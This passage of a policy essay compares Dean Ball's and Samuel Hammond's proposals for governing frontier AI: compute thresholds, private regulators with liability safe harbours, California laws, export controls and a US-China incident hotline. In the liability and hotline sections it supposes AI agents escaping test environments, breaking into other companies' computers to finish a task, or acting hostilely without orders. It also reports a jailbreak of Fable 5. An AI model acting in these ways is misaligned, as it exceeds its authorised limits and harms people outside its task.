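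His figures show how fast this could happen. He estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency by about 400 per cent a year and that any given capability becomes roughly ten times cheaper in 12 months. If 400 per cent means a fourfold gain, cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5. At these rates, if a training run exactly at a legal threshold cost $100 million, the same amount of computing would cost $16 million two years later, so much smaller companies could cross the threshold. Matching the original model would then take only a sixteenth of the computing, well below the threshold.

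Models are also becoming harder to define, because developers adjust them almost weekly and a model that learns continuously would never be finished. Reasoning models such as o1 gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run, and Ball says many of the thresholds written before these models existed would not have covered them.

He would therefore regulate companies, an approach called entity-based regulation. A law could identify them by their annual spending on AI research, the kind of trigger that he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan examine in a companion paper. The law would cover everything a company builds, including models it uses only internally, as well as its security and research practices. Because there are few such companies, the government could keep track of them without first becoming much more capable.

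Hammond wanted temporary compute thresholds to select the same companies for safety tests and disclosure, which he thought was about as light as regulation could be. He also warned that rules on how people use AI often reach much further than rules on the technology. Ball mostly agrees, but he adds that if a model helped criminals commit 10,000 frauds in a day, a law that dealt only with its users would leave the police to pursue every case and give the developer little reason to prevent more.

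Ball and Hammond disagree less than Ball's remark that thresholds would "age really poorly" suggests, because Hammond never claimed that they would age well. They disagree about whether a temporary test stays temporary. SB 53 came a year after Hammond's theses and still relies on a compute number, which is some evidence for Ball's view. But a bad threshold does much less damage in SB 53 than it would have in SB 1047. A small company that crosses it by accident has to post a report on its website, and faces the heavier duties only if its revenue passes $500 million.

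A spending test has gaps too. It would miss a small laboratory that cheaply matched last year's best model, even though the new model would be just as useful for a cyberattack. Ball accepts this gap because he wants to govern the frontier, where dangerous capabilities appear first and society has had the least time to prepare. A company might also try to avoid the test by dividing its research among subsidiaries, so the test would need to count affiliates' spending together.

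### Ball's plan for private governance

Ball thinks a single government regulator would be a poor choice to oversee AI companies, partly because it would need to use frontier AI itself and agencies adopt technology slowly. It might also be short of money. Both parties often support limits on chip exports to China, but Ball says the bureau that enforces them lacks the budget and computer systems it needs. A single regulator would also be an obvious target for lobbying by every profession that AI threatened.

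He proposes a market in regulation instead, an idea he takes largely from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators. Its members would include the heads of relevant science agencies and people appointed by Congress and the president. It judges whether applicants are competent and independent of the industry, but has no broad power to write rules.
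2. Each private regulator publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer may choose one of these regulators and ask for certification. The regulator audits it once a year.
4. A certified developer gets a safe harbour, which means that nobody can sue it in tort for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if the regulator withdraws its certificate. The protection also doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
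6. The commission checks the regulators and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations. Every developer certified by that regulator then loses its protection.

The last step is Ball's main defence against a race to the bottom. If two companies choose the most lenient regulator and one of them causes a disaster, the other also loses its protection, so each has a reason to avoid a regulator known for lax oversight.

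The private regulators would need experts, many of whom would come from AI companies and own shares in them. Ball suggests making these experts sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, or capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

A *tort* is a wrongful injury to a person or their property for which the victim can sue. Under the usual standard, negligence, a developer would pay if it had taken less care than a court thought reasonable. Ball compares AI to other basic technologies. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company whose lines the criminal used, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes committed with electricity. He also imagines a spring whose water gives full human intelligence to people who are still "basically apes". If sellers were liable for everything anyone later did with that intelligence, none would stay in business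 for long.

Ball's own paper gives a reason to doubt the comparison with phones. A phone company usually doesn't know what its callers are planning, but an AI company can monitor requests and train a model to refuse some of them. Ball lists both safeguards among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. The analogy therefore supports shielding a developer from liability for misuse it couldn't reasonably have stopped, but not for misuse that a simple filter would have caught. In his plan, the private regulator has to distinguish between the two.

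Ball's practical complaints about courts are more persuasive. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if somebody else is more to blame. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest target for an injured person's lawyers. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order the accidents happened. Victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

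But Ball's plan, unlike the vaccine scheme, includes no fund to pay victims. Someone who lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud could sue only the criminal, who may be abroad or penniless.

The protection doesn't cover claims under civil rights or consumer law, or harm from a company's own use of its models. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment and began to defraud people, the developer could still be liable. It is less clear whether the protection would apply if a customer gave an agent a legitimate task and the agent broke into another company's computers to finish it, because the customer didn't misuse the agent and the developer wasn't running it. A law based on Ball's plan would have to address this case explicitly, because it is likely to be common.

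### What lawmakers and companies adopted

California enacted a much weaker version of this in September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If they do, they may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. An audit gives the developer no immunity, because it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

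That removes the reward Ball's plan relied on. A company might still want an audit to reassure its customers, and Ball thinks reputation may matter more to AI companies than an ordinary fine. SB 813 will show whether reputation is enough, though not soon. The law takes effect on 1 January, but the agency has until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version would have gone further by setting up a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

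A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that the state must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling an audit of compliance with California's AI laws. They may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, and the state can remove violators from the registry or refer them to the Attorney General.

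This is rather close to occupational licensing, which Ball considers one of the main dangers of state AI law. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements. The exemption has a sensible reason, since another state board already supervises them, but established professions also tend to get arrangements like this.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord relies on the companies to oversee themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of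 all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or testing method.

| | Ball's plan | SB 813 | AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone who audits compliance with state AI law | Nobody, though six companies signed |
| Who approves the overseer | A government commission | A state agency | A state agency, through a registry | No public body |
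| What a developer gains | Protection from suits over misuse | Evidence for use in a lawsuit | No legal protection | No legal protection |
| What happens to a lax overseer | It loses its licence, and its clients lose their protection | It can lose its designation | It can lose its registration | The Accord sets no penalty |

Like Ball's plan, the Accord includes an outside auditor, but it assigns no one to audit that auditor. Its four commitments also don't require companies to publish the auditor's findings, so it does little to provide the public knowledge that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted. The Accord may not be final, since the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

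The Obernolte–Trahan draft was stricter than any of these because it made audits by licensed private overseers compulsory. Ball had proposed the same kind of overseers but let developers choose whether to opt in.

### Will the overseers be strict enough?

Ball calls the threat to revoke a regulator's licence "a blunt instrument", and the commission may be unwilling to carry it out. If three of the handful of frontier developers chose the same regulator and it was negligent, the commission could punish it only by revoking its licence, which would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Officials would hesitate to do that to companies on which much of the economy relied, and the companies would know it. A smaller penalty, such as a fine on the regulator alone, would be easier to impose.

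*Liability for Misuse of Models*, an essay sympathetic to the plan, suggests another way to make regulators careful. Each would deposit money that it could lose if it did its job badly, and the deposits could also compensate victims. The essay argues that losing future fees is too weak a threat for a regulator willing to relax its standards for a quick profit. It also reports that Ball, when asked for a working example of competition between regulators, named AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market. Companies listed there must hire one of several private advisers, who check that they meet the rules and report breaches. AIM shows that such a market can exist, but its advisers mostly protect people who chose to invest, while a model's victims may never have used it.

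Another worry is that a company with legal protection will take less care. An example with invented figures shows when this is right. A $30 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $1 billion fraud from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, so it prevents an expected $40 million of harm and is worth buying. A company that had to pay for all the harm would buy it. If courts made the company pay in only one case out of four, the safeguard would save it an expected $10 million, so the company would not buy it. A company with a safe harbour would save nothing in damages and would buy the safeguard only if its regulator insisted.

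Compared with present law, under which companies face unpredictable courts, the plan would make a company more careful if the regulator is strict and less careful if the regulator is lax. Liability is weaker still for catastrophes, because the damage can exceed everything the company owns.

Ball would accept a compromise in which the safe harbour ends above some level of damage, such as $500 million, or becomes a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. *Liability for Misuse of Models* treats such a limit as essential but suggests a much lower one, two or three times the median of very large jury awards, or roughly $50–70 million. It would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers their own reasons to examine a company's safety tests. But a lower limit makes the safe harbour less attractive, and a voluntary scheme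 can't protect anyone if developers stay out of it.

The policy writer Anton Leicht likes the general approach but has three objections. The first concerns the liability law that makes developers want to join. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, he argues that if the courts are as bad as Ball says, the government should fix them, but the plan depends on developers continuing to fear them. Ball replied that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht answered that the plan leaves that liability in place for everyone who doesn't join, including the makers of the next new technology. Leicht seems right. The compromise with a presumption of care would help somewhat, because it relies on the courts' ability to judge evidence as well as on developers' fear of them.

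Leicht's second objection is that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. Officials might exempt favoured developers from private oversight on the grounds that their secrets are too sensitive to share, or hold private regulators to security standards so expensive that few could enter the market. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that in June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The system doesn't replace private oversight, but it shows that officials want to examine the models themselves.

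Ball later treats the same danger as a reason to adopt his plan. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he wants private institutions to stand between the national security agencies and the AI companies, so that the state has some influence over the technology without taking it over. He borrows the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase for this, "sustainable methods of perpetual interference". This would work only if the institutions were well established before the agencies decided they wanted control, and California's will barely exist before 2028.

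The third objection is the most serious for someone with Ball's expectations. A company that believes it is about to release a system that will transform the world may not care what a court will say in five years. It could leave the scheme, and a private regulator would have no power to stop the release. Leicht concludes that the government must keep the ability to step in before a release. He worries that it will lose that ability if private bodies do all the everyday work, since the people who can recognise a dangerous model are the ones who examine ordinary models.

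Ball says his framework is for the transition to advanced AI and that a different, perhaps stricter, system may have to follow. But the release Leicht has in mind would come during that transition. Ball put general superintelligence five to ten years away, and his plan still relies on the threat of a lawsuit to make the company that builds it act responsibly.

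## When they call for state action: catastrophic misuse, chips and China

One reason Ball wants any state involvement is that the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he defends his one exception, catastrophic risk, with three reasons about the risk itself. He adds that the national security agencies will try to control frontier AI whatever anyone else wants.

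His first reason is that large-scale death and destruction are very bad. This doesn't justify state action by itself, because AI companies presumably want to avoid catastrophes too. He then argues that national defence is one of the main purposes of having a state. Even libertarians who want a minimal state usually want it to defend the country, and an attack on power stations is an attack on the country whether the weapon is a missile or software. This makes preventing such attacks the state's job, but it doesn't establish which powers the state needs to do it. Finally, he argues that markets give companies too little incentive to prevent such disasters.

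### When a company cannot pay

Ball imagines that Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, releases a model that someone uses for a cyberattack. The attack does $5 trillion of damage and the victims sue. Anthropic can pay them at most $800 billion, so they bear at least $4.2 trillion of the loss.

Ball doesn't say how likely the attack is, but if the probability were, for example, 1 per cent, the expected harm would be $50 billion and Anthropic's expected loss would be at most $8 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an expected $25 billion of harm but save Anthropic at most $4 billion. If it cost $10 billion, it would be worthwhile for the country, but Anthropic would lose money by paying for it.

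Anthropic has even less financial incentive to adopt safeguards that only limit the damage. Suppose a safeguard could not prevent the attack but would cut the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. It would save everyone else an expected $40 billion, but it would save Anthropic nothing because the company would go bankrupt either way.

This is the judgment-proof problem, named after defendants who cannot pay what a court orders. The standard work on it in law and economics is Steven Shavell's 1986 article "The Judgment Proof Problem". In 1984, Shavell had argued that regulation has an advantage over liability when the people who cause harm can't pay for it, and that liability has an advantage when they understand the risk better than officials do. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI, since the companies can't pay for a catastrophe and know far more about their models than any agency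 does. This helps explain why Ball wants private overseers with technical staff.

Ball slightly overstates the case when he writes that a company has "little incentive" to avoid such a disaster. Any board would take an expected loss of $8 billion seriously, and most executives don't want to cause deaths. But the incentive is still only about a sixth of what it should be.

The calculation is the same whether or not a person misused the model. If an AI agent did $5 trillion of damage without anyone telling it to, Anthropic would still be bankrupt and the victims would still not be fully compensated. Ball restricts catastrophic risk to human misuse, so his economic reason covers more cases than his definition does.

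### Mythos

Ball usually wants legislators to wait until they can see a problem. He thinks they can already see the risk of catastrophic misuse, because AI systems have shown that they could help someone attack hospitals or banks. He is therefore willing to let legislators act before anyone has used that capability to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's Mythos model tested this view in spring 2026. Mythos could find software security flaws that only elite specialists could find before, and Anthropic gave it to a small group of companies instead of releasing it to the public. Ball wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) that senior Trump officials had played down catastrophic risk until then, and that this had left the White House unprepared. He also thought it had been bad politics to treat every AI law as equally damaging. He expected the public and business leaders to demand action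 once the danger became easy to see, and thought officials who had denied the problem might panic. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, now accepted that companies could not release models like Mythos to everyone as soon as they were ready.

Some people still thought Anthropic was exaggerating for publicity, or pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which performed similarly in some ways. Ball answered that Mythos remained clearly better at finding flaws, and that competitors would soon match it anyway. He took more seriously the argument that most attackers trick people with fake emails and don't need to exploit software flaws. But attackers rely on tricks partly because flaws have been so expensive to find. If AI makes flaws cheap to find, defenders will have to worry about both.

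Ball nevertheless thought that overreaction could do much more damage than underreaction. A company that maintains software wants to find and fix its flaws, but a government may want to keep a flaw secret so that its spies can use it. Ball says the American government has done this with widely used products from American companies. An overreaction would probably give the state more control over models like Mythos, and the state is the only legitimate institution with a reason to leave software insecure.

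Ball would happily trade some of America's offensive capability for safer software, though he does not want the country to give it up. An interagency group, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, decides whether the US government discloses the software flaws it finds. China, Russia and Iran have no known equivalent. A flaw that Mythos helps Microsoft fix may therefore be one that a foreign intelligence service has been using for years.

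Software companies' incentives to fix flaws are more mixed than Ball suggests. Fixing old products costs money, and flaws often harm people who aren't the company's customers. His argument about Anthropic also applies here, since a software company couldn't pay for $5 trillion in damage from an attack either. He is right that governments have an additional reason to leave flaws unfixed, but that doesn't mean companies will fix them fast enough without pressure.

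Ball proposed a staggered release for the next few months. The Commerce Department's testing centre would work with the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to set a limit on how good a model could be at finding flaws before its developer had to delay public release. The limit could never be lower than the score of the world's best open model. Developers could immediately release a model that improved at other things but stayed within the limit.

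This floor makes sense, because withholding a skill that anyone can download mostly deprives defenders of it. But under it, one reckless release anywhere, for example by a Chinese company, raises the limit for everybody.

Ball suggested testing each model three times, first without safeguards, then with its built-in safeguards, and then with outer layers of monitoring added. The final score would be an average of the three, perhaps weighted. A simple average could be misleading. Suppose the limit is 50 and a model scores 90 with no safeguards, 40 with the built-in ones and 5 with monitoring added. Its average is 45, so it passes, even though anyone who stole the model and removed its safeguards would have the version that scored 90. A sensible weighting would depend on how hard the safeguards are to remove.

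Ball's plan is close to licensing, which he normally opposes. It would make developers wait for the result of a government test, which even SB 1047, the bill he fought in 2024, did not do. But he limits the test to one dangerous skill and a short period, and he thought the alternative was worse. By his account, Anthropic asked the White House for permission to give Mythos to more companies that run critical infrastructure, and the White House refused with no formal process or particular legal authority. He called this "basically a licensing regime" and judged it worse than the direction of policy under President Biden.

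He did not want the testing centre to keep the job for long or do it alone. It belongs to a standards agency that is not used to regulating anyone, and he wrote that the White House had dismissed its new director for having worked at Anthropic. For the longer term, he wanted government, AI developers and infrastructure companies to form a consortium to share news of flaws. He also wanted research into software that can be mathematically proved secure, which will make delaying models less important if it succeeds.

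### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Hammond had proposed much stronger intervention three years earlier. In May 2023 he called for a new Manhattan Project, named after the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Under the plan in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), the government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. It would also build secure data centres with no connection to outside networks, some for academics to study the insides of large models and others to train models for the government's own use.

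He sorted AI research into three tiers modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. He used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as the reference point.

| Tier | Work it covers | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Research and products that use or extend existing large models | Nothing new |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights private |
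| Red | The largest and riskiest training runs | Train only in secure government data centres, under official oversight |

Hammond wanted the government to train models far more powerful than any company could profitably build, including some that might be dangerous, so that researchers could see the problems years early. He did not want to slow AI down. He thought several billion dollars would be enough, compared with his estimates of up to $200 million for training GPT-4 and $24 billion in today's money for the original Manhattan Project.

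He admitted that the project might itself produce a hostile superintelligence, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. If controlling such a system is as hard as the pessimists believe, he wrote, "we're either dead anyway" or the project will supply real evidence for shutting everything down. The "dead anyway" claim is weak because, by his own description, the government would build these models years before the market did. If they turned out to be uncontrollable, the project would have taken away years that people needed to prepare.

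In the same essay, Hammond opposed sweeping licensing because he thought it would hurt open source research, do little to stop criminals and let established industries protect themselves. This can be reconciled with his proposal that companies train their largest models only on government property, because he objects mainly to the breadth of licensing and to the ordinary regulatory process. The Red tier would directly affect a few developers, rather than the thousands affected by a licence for every language model.

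By December 2023, Hammond was supporting something much milder. President Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to require safety tests for the most powerful models. Hammond told a House subcommittee that this was justified because such models posed real risks to national security. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. He estimated that the higher threshold was about a hundred times GPT-4's total. He acknowledged that dangerous abilities do not always track computing power, and he approved of letting the Commerce Secretary update the criteria.

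Under the order, companies that rent out computing power would also have to report the identity of foreign customers training models on that scale. Hammond compared this to banks' identity checks, and he wanted Congress to make sure the requirement didn't become cumbersome or gradually expand.

In his Ninety-five Theses of 2024, Hammond argued that close monitoring of frontier models was in the national interest. He thought people could be ambivalent about most AI regulation and still want to watch the leading laboratories. He argued that the cost of safety tests and disclosure would not be a serious barrier for a company spending over $100 million on a training run. He also called the creation of superintelligence dangerous and destabilising regardless of how hard alignment turns out to be, whereas Ball is sceptical about existential risk.

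Monitoring is of little use unless the government can also delay a model that tests show to be dangerous, and a duty to report test results doesn't give it that power. Hammond's Red tier would have provided it, and so would Ball's test for models like Mythos. Ball arrived at his proposal only after seeing what Mythos could do, while Hammond based his on forecasts that AGI would arrive in 2026.

### Chips and the machines that make them

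Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*, Hammond (2024) asked Congress to give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules, the full $223.4 million it had requested. He cited a congressional report that the bureau had recently had only one in-house Mandarin speaker, and wrote that its agents were tracking smugglers with Google searches and giant spreadsheets.

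He also expected the work to grow, because the rules restrict chips above a fixed level of performance, and more of each year's production passes that level as chips improve. The controls therefore have a greater effect each year but also become harder to enforce. Hammond asked the government to study whether Chinese companies were getting around them by renting computing power abroad, and whether a device built into each chip could help show who was using it.

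In August 2026 he went further and joined officials from American Compass and Heritage Action, two conservative groups, in a letter asking the Republican leaders of the House to put three bills into the annual defence act (Foundation for American Innovation, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, 2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the existing limits on the most advanced chips into law and add conditions to the sale of others. The Chip Security Act would require technology that verifies a chip's location. The MATCH Act would bring allied countries' rules on chipmaking equipment into line with America's.

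Ball has said less about chips than about the machines that make them. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told a House subcommittee that large gaps in the export rules for this equipment had helped China advance. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all the machines that print advanced circuits with light. In 2019, at President Trump's request, the Netherlands blocked sales of ASML's best machines to Chinese firms, but it allowed sales of some older models for making ordinary chips. Chinese firms stockpiled these or moved them to more advanced production lines. Ball said every Huawei AI chip is made with this older type of machine.

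He wanted more diplomacy and, if that failed quickly, use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States restrict foreign goods that contain or directly depend on American technology. This is a strong power for a classical liberal to recommend because it extends American rules to companies in other countries.

Ball and Hammond agree on controls for chipmaking equipment, where the MATCH Act does much of what Ball asked for. Hammond also clearly supports tighter controls on the chips themselves, but Ball hasn't committed himself to them in the same way. He noted a "vigorous debate" about whether the chip controls were wise and put it aside. The AI Action Plan, which he helped to draft, endorses denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, but he worked on it as a staff member, so it may not reflect his own view.

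Critics argue that export controls cost American companies sales and encourage China to build a rival industry. O'Bagy, who directs federal policy at the technology trade group TechNet, says broad controls give foreign governments and companies a reason to rely less on American technology. A trade group has an interest in saying so, but Ball's testimony supports part of the argument. He said toolmakers in other countries sold more to China after the United States restricted American toolmakers, so American companies lost revenue and China still got similar machines. He also accepted that chip controls threaten the position Nvidia and AMD hold because developers around the world build software for their chips.

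McFaul adds a security argument in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*. He argues that a China dependent on foreign trade has more to lose by invading Taiwan, so separating the American and Chinese economies would weaken a deterrent to war. He estimates that a sharp separation would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years. But Hammond and Ball do not propose ending trade with China, and McFaul would also deny China technology that threatens American security.

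The evidence from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, can support either side of the debate over chip controls. Hammond's letter cites reports that the model's developer trained it on restricted Nvidia chips, at least partly in China. A critic could conclude that the controls don't work, while a supporter could reply that a leading Chinese developer would not bother with restricted American chips if Chinese ones were good enough. Neither argument shows how capable Chinese AI would have been without the controls, which we would need to know to judge whether they are worthwhile.

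The objection is probably strongest against blocking sales of chips to China while allowing sales of chipmaking machines. Chinese chipmakers then face less foreign competition at home and can buy the equipment they need to supply that market. Controls on the machines are harder to dismiss, provided that the Netherlands and Japan enforce them too.

### The hotline

The two countries have also begun to cooperate a little. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 26 September that the two governments would meet by November for a new dialogue. They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. On 21 October FAI, where Hammond directs the work on superintelligence, published "The U.S.-China Hotline for Super Intelligence Is a Great Step Forward".

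The proposed hotline between the US and China is meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a case in which an autonomous system does something hostile without orders and another country's automated defences respond before anyone has considered what happened. A quick message could stop the exchange if the other side believed it.

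The governments still had to decide when to send an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent breaking into computers in either country might be enough to trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold could swamp the channel with minor incidents, while a high one might delay an alert until the damage was bad. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported on 12 November that the two sides were still developing the channel.

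Triolo also points out that each government first needs a way to make its own companies report incidents. Anyone who supports the hotline therefore has a reason to support at least one requirement for developers. The deadlines in the New York and California laws would usually be far too long, because a warning meant to stop a mistaken counterattack may have to arrive within minutes.

### One principle or several exceptions?

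The interventions Ball supports mostly follow the principle that the state should act when a private decision exposes outsiders to a huge security risk that they can't refuse and no court could remedy. This principle covers delaying a model like Mythos. It also covers the hotline, since only governments can reassure each other that an attack was an accident.

Export controls are harder to reconcile with Ball's reluctance to turn his own forecasts into policy, because they impose costs on companies now based on a forecast about how another government will use AI later. He could reply that most classical liberals accept limits on selling weapons to a rival. That reply depends on advanced chips and the machines that make them being like weapons. If they are more like steel, which armies and civilians both need, he has to justify the controls separately as an exception.

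The principle also has no obvious boundary. In his testimony, Ball asked whether to let China gain a foothold even in the cheap chips used in cars and household appliances, and he left the answer to Congress. He was right that a country that controlled the supply of these chips could halt another country's economy. But if national security extends to the chips in household appliances, it can justify almost any intervention, including the state control of AI that he fears at home.

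Hammond thinks freedom requires a capable state, so he can ask for a better-funded export bureau, closer monitoring of a few companies and a government research programme without making an exception to his principles. His approach gives less guidance on when the state should stop. In 2023 it led him to propose that companies train the most powerful models only in government data centres, which comes close to the state monopoly that Ball calls "the ultimate dystopia to avoid".

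## The libertarian case against special rules for frontier AI

Libertarians mostly share Ball's fear of a state monopoly on AI. Ball would give the state a narrow role in preventing catastrophes so that it has less excuse to take a larger one, but libertarians would deny it even the narrow role. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has argued this since at least 2023, when he wrote that policymakers were about to accept authoritarian control of computing and science, "a very real existential risk", to avoid a hypothetical one from AGI.

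### Uses, not models

The argument starts with laws that already apply to AI. Using a chatbot to cheat pensioners is fraud, using one to break into a hospital's computers violates hacking laws, and a company that builds its product carelessly risks a negligence suit. Thierer's testimony to a House committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, quotes a statement that laws on discrimination and data security apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". In 2023 Thierer counted 2.1 million federal employees, 50 independent commissions and 434 federal departments, and suggested finding out whether they could cope with AI before creating another agency.

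Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, takes the same approach to liability and would leave general tort law alone. He objects to states creating new grounds for suing developers over what other people do with their models, because he thinks such laws divert enforcement from the wrongdoer to whoever has the most money. His position protects developers less than Ball's plan for private governance, which would also shield certified companies from many ordinary lawsuits.

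On this view, risk comes from what people do with a model. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix them or a thief exploit them, so a rule on the model restricts both. In May 2026 the White House adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that companies might release models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Encode reported. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* replied that AI models are not drugs. A drug trial tests one compound against one disease, whereas nobody can list everything people will ask of a general-purpose model.

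Caution also has drawbacks that are hard to see. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, defends "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new systems without prior approval. He argues that when regulators block a product, people lose both the product and whatever they would have learned from using it. His examples are nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. He accepts that precaution may be necessary for some uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, though this exception mainly restrains the government.

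This is a good case against broad rules on ordinary AI products, and Ball accepts most of it. It is weaker for catastrophes, because the threat of punishment afterwards may not deter someone willing to start a pandemic. That person may not fear punishment, and the police may not be able to reach them.

### Open models

Special rules may also help the largest companies. A rule that costs $2 million a year to follow would take 0.04 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $5 billion and 20 per cent from one that earns $10 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has often heard this complaint and, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), answered that his company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. That may be true, but a rule can favour large companies even if its supporters didn't intend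 it to.

The problem is worse for open models. A developer can't take back a published model, so a test before release is the only chance to stop it, which gives officials a reason to be stricter. Delay also hurts small developers more than large ones. Pethokoukis, in *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, draws on Thierer's account of informal security reviews that can hold up a model with little explanation. He calls this a dicey situation for a wealthy company and "an impossible one for an open-model startup".

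The objection is much weaker against SB 53, which imposes few requirements on smaller developers. It is strongest against pre-release review and liability for misuse, the same policies that make Ball worry about open models.

A commenter on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, went further, arguing that AI only makes dangerous information "marginally more accessible", so controlling AI amounts to controlling information. The claim about access was reasonable for early chatbots, but Mythos found software flaws that nobody had written down, so it was not just making existing information easier to find.

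An American rule can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open model, which weakens the case for restricting American ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues in its title that fear of open models is "ceding ground to China". It dates policymakers' nervousness to roughly the past 18 months, a period that included the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. But American attackers will also be able to download whatever Chinese developers publish, and laws against misuse will reach them only after the misuse.

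### How a small power grows

Libertarians also doubt that modest rules will stay modest. Laws without an expiry date tend to remain in force, as Lawfare argues in the case of SB 53. Cato, the libertarian think tank, says voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice if government buyers insist on them or courts treat them as the measure of reasonable care. An official who can block a release can also demand other things in return for approving it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, warns that an administration could begin with a sensible safety condition and move on to controlling what a model may say. It notes that China's registration process for AI turned into a licensing regime. The comparison is imperfect because China's government faces no independent courts or opposition party, but a closer example soon followed in America.

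President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary reviews seemed to rule out licensing. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* highlights a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were subject to export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even Anthropic's own employees in San Francisco. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that a company can't enforce this when its customers sign up with an email address. By midnight, Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone.

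The government apparently issued the order because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about security flaws. R Street says the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. Frazier objects that nobody could have known the rule in advance, that the public heard of it from Anthropic rather than the government, and that export law may not cover AI models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

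In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato essay, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He thinks it may be worse than formal licensing, because a drug regulator at least has to give technical reasons and work within limits set by Congress. R Street worries more about later presidents, because now that one administration has used export controls this way, any other can do the same to a company it dislikes.

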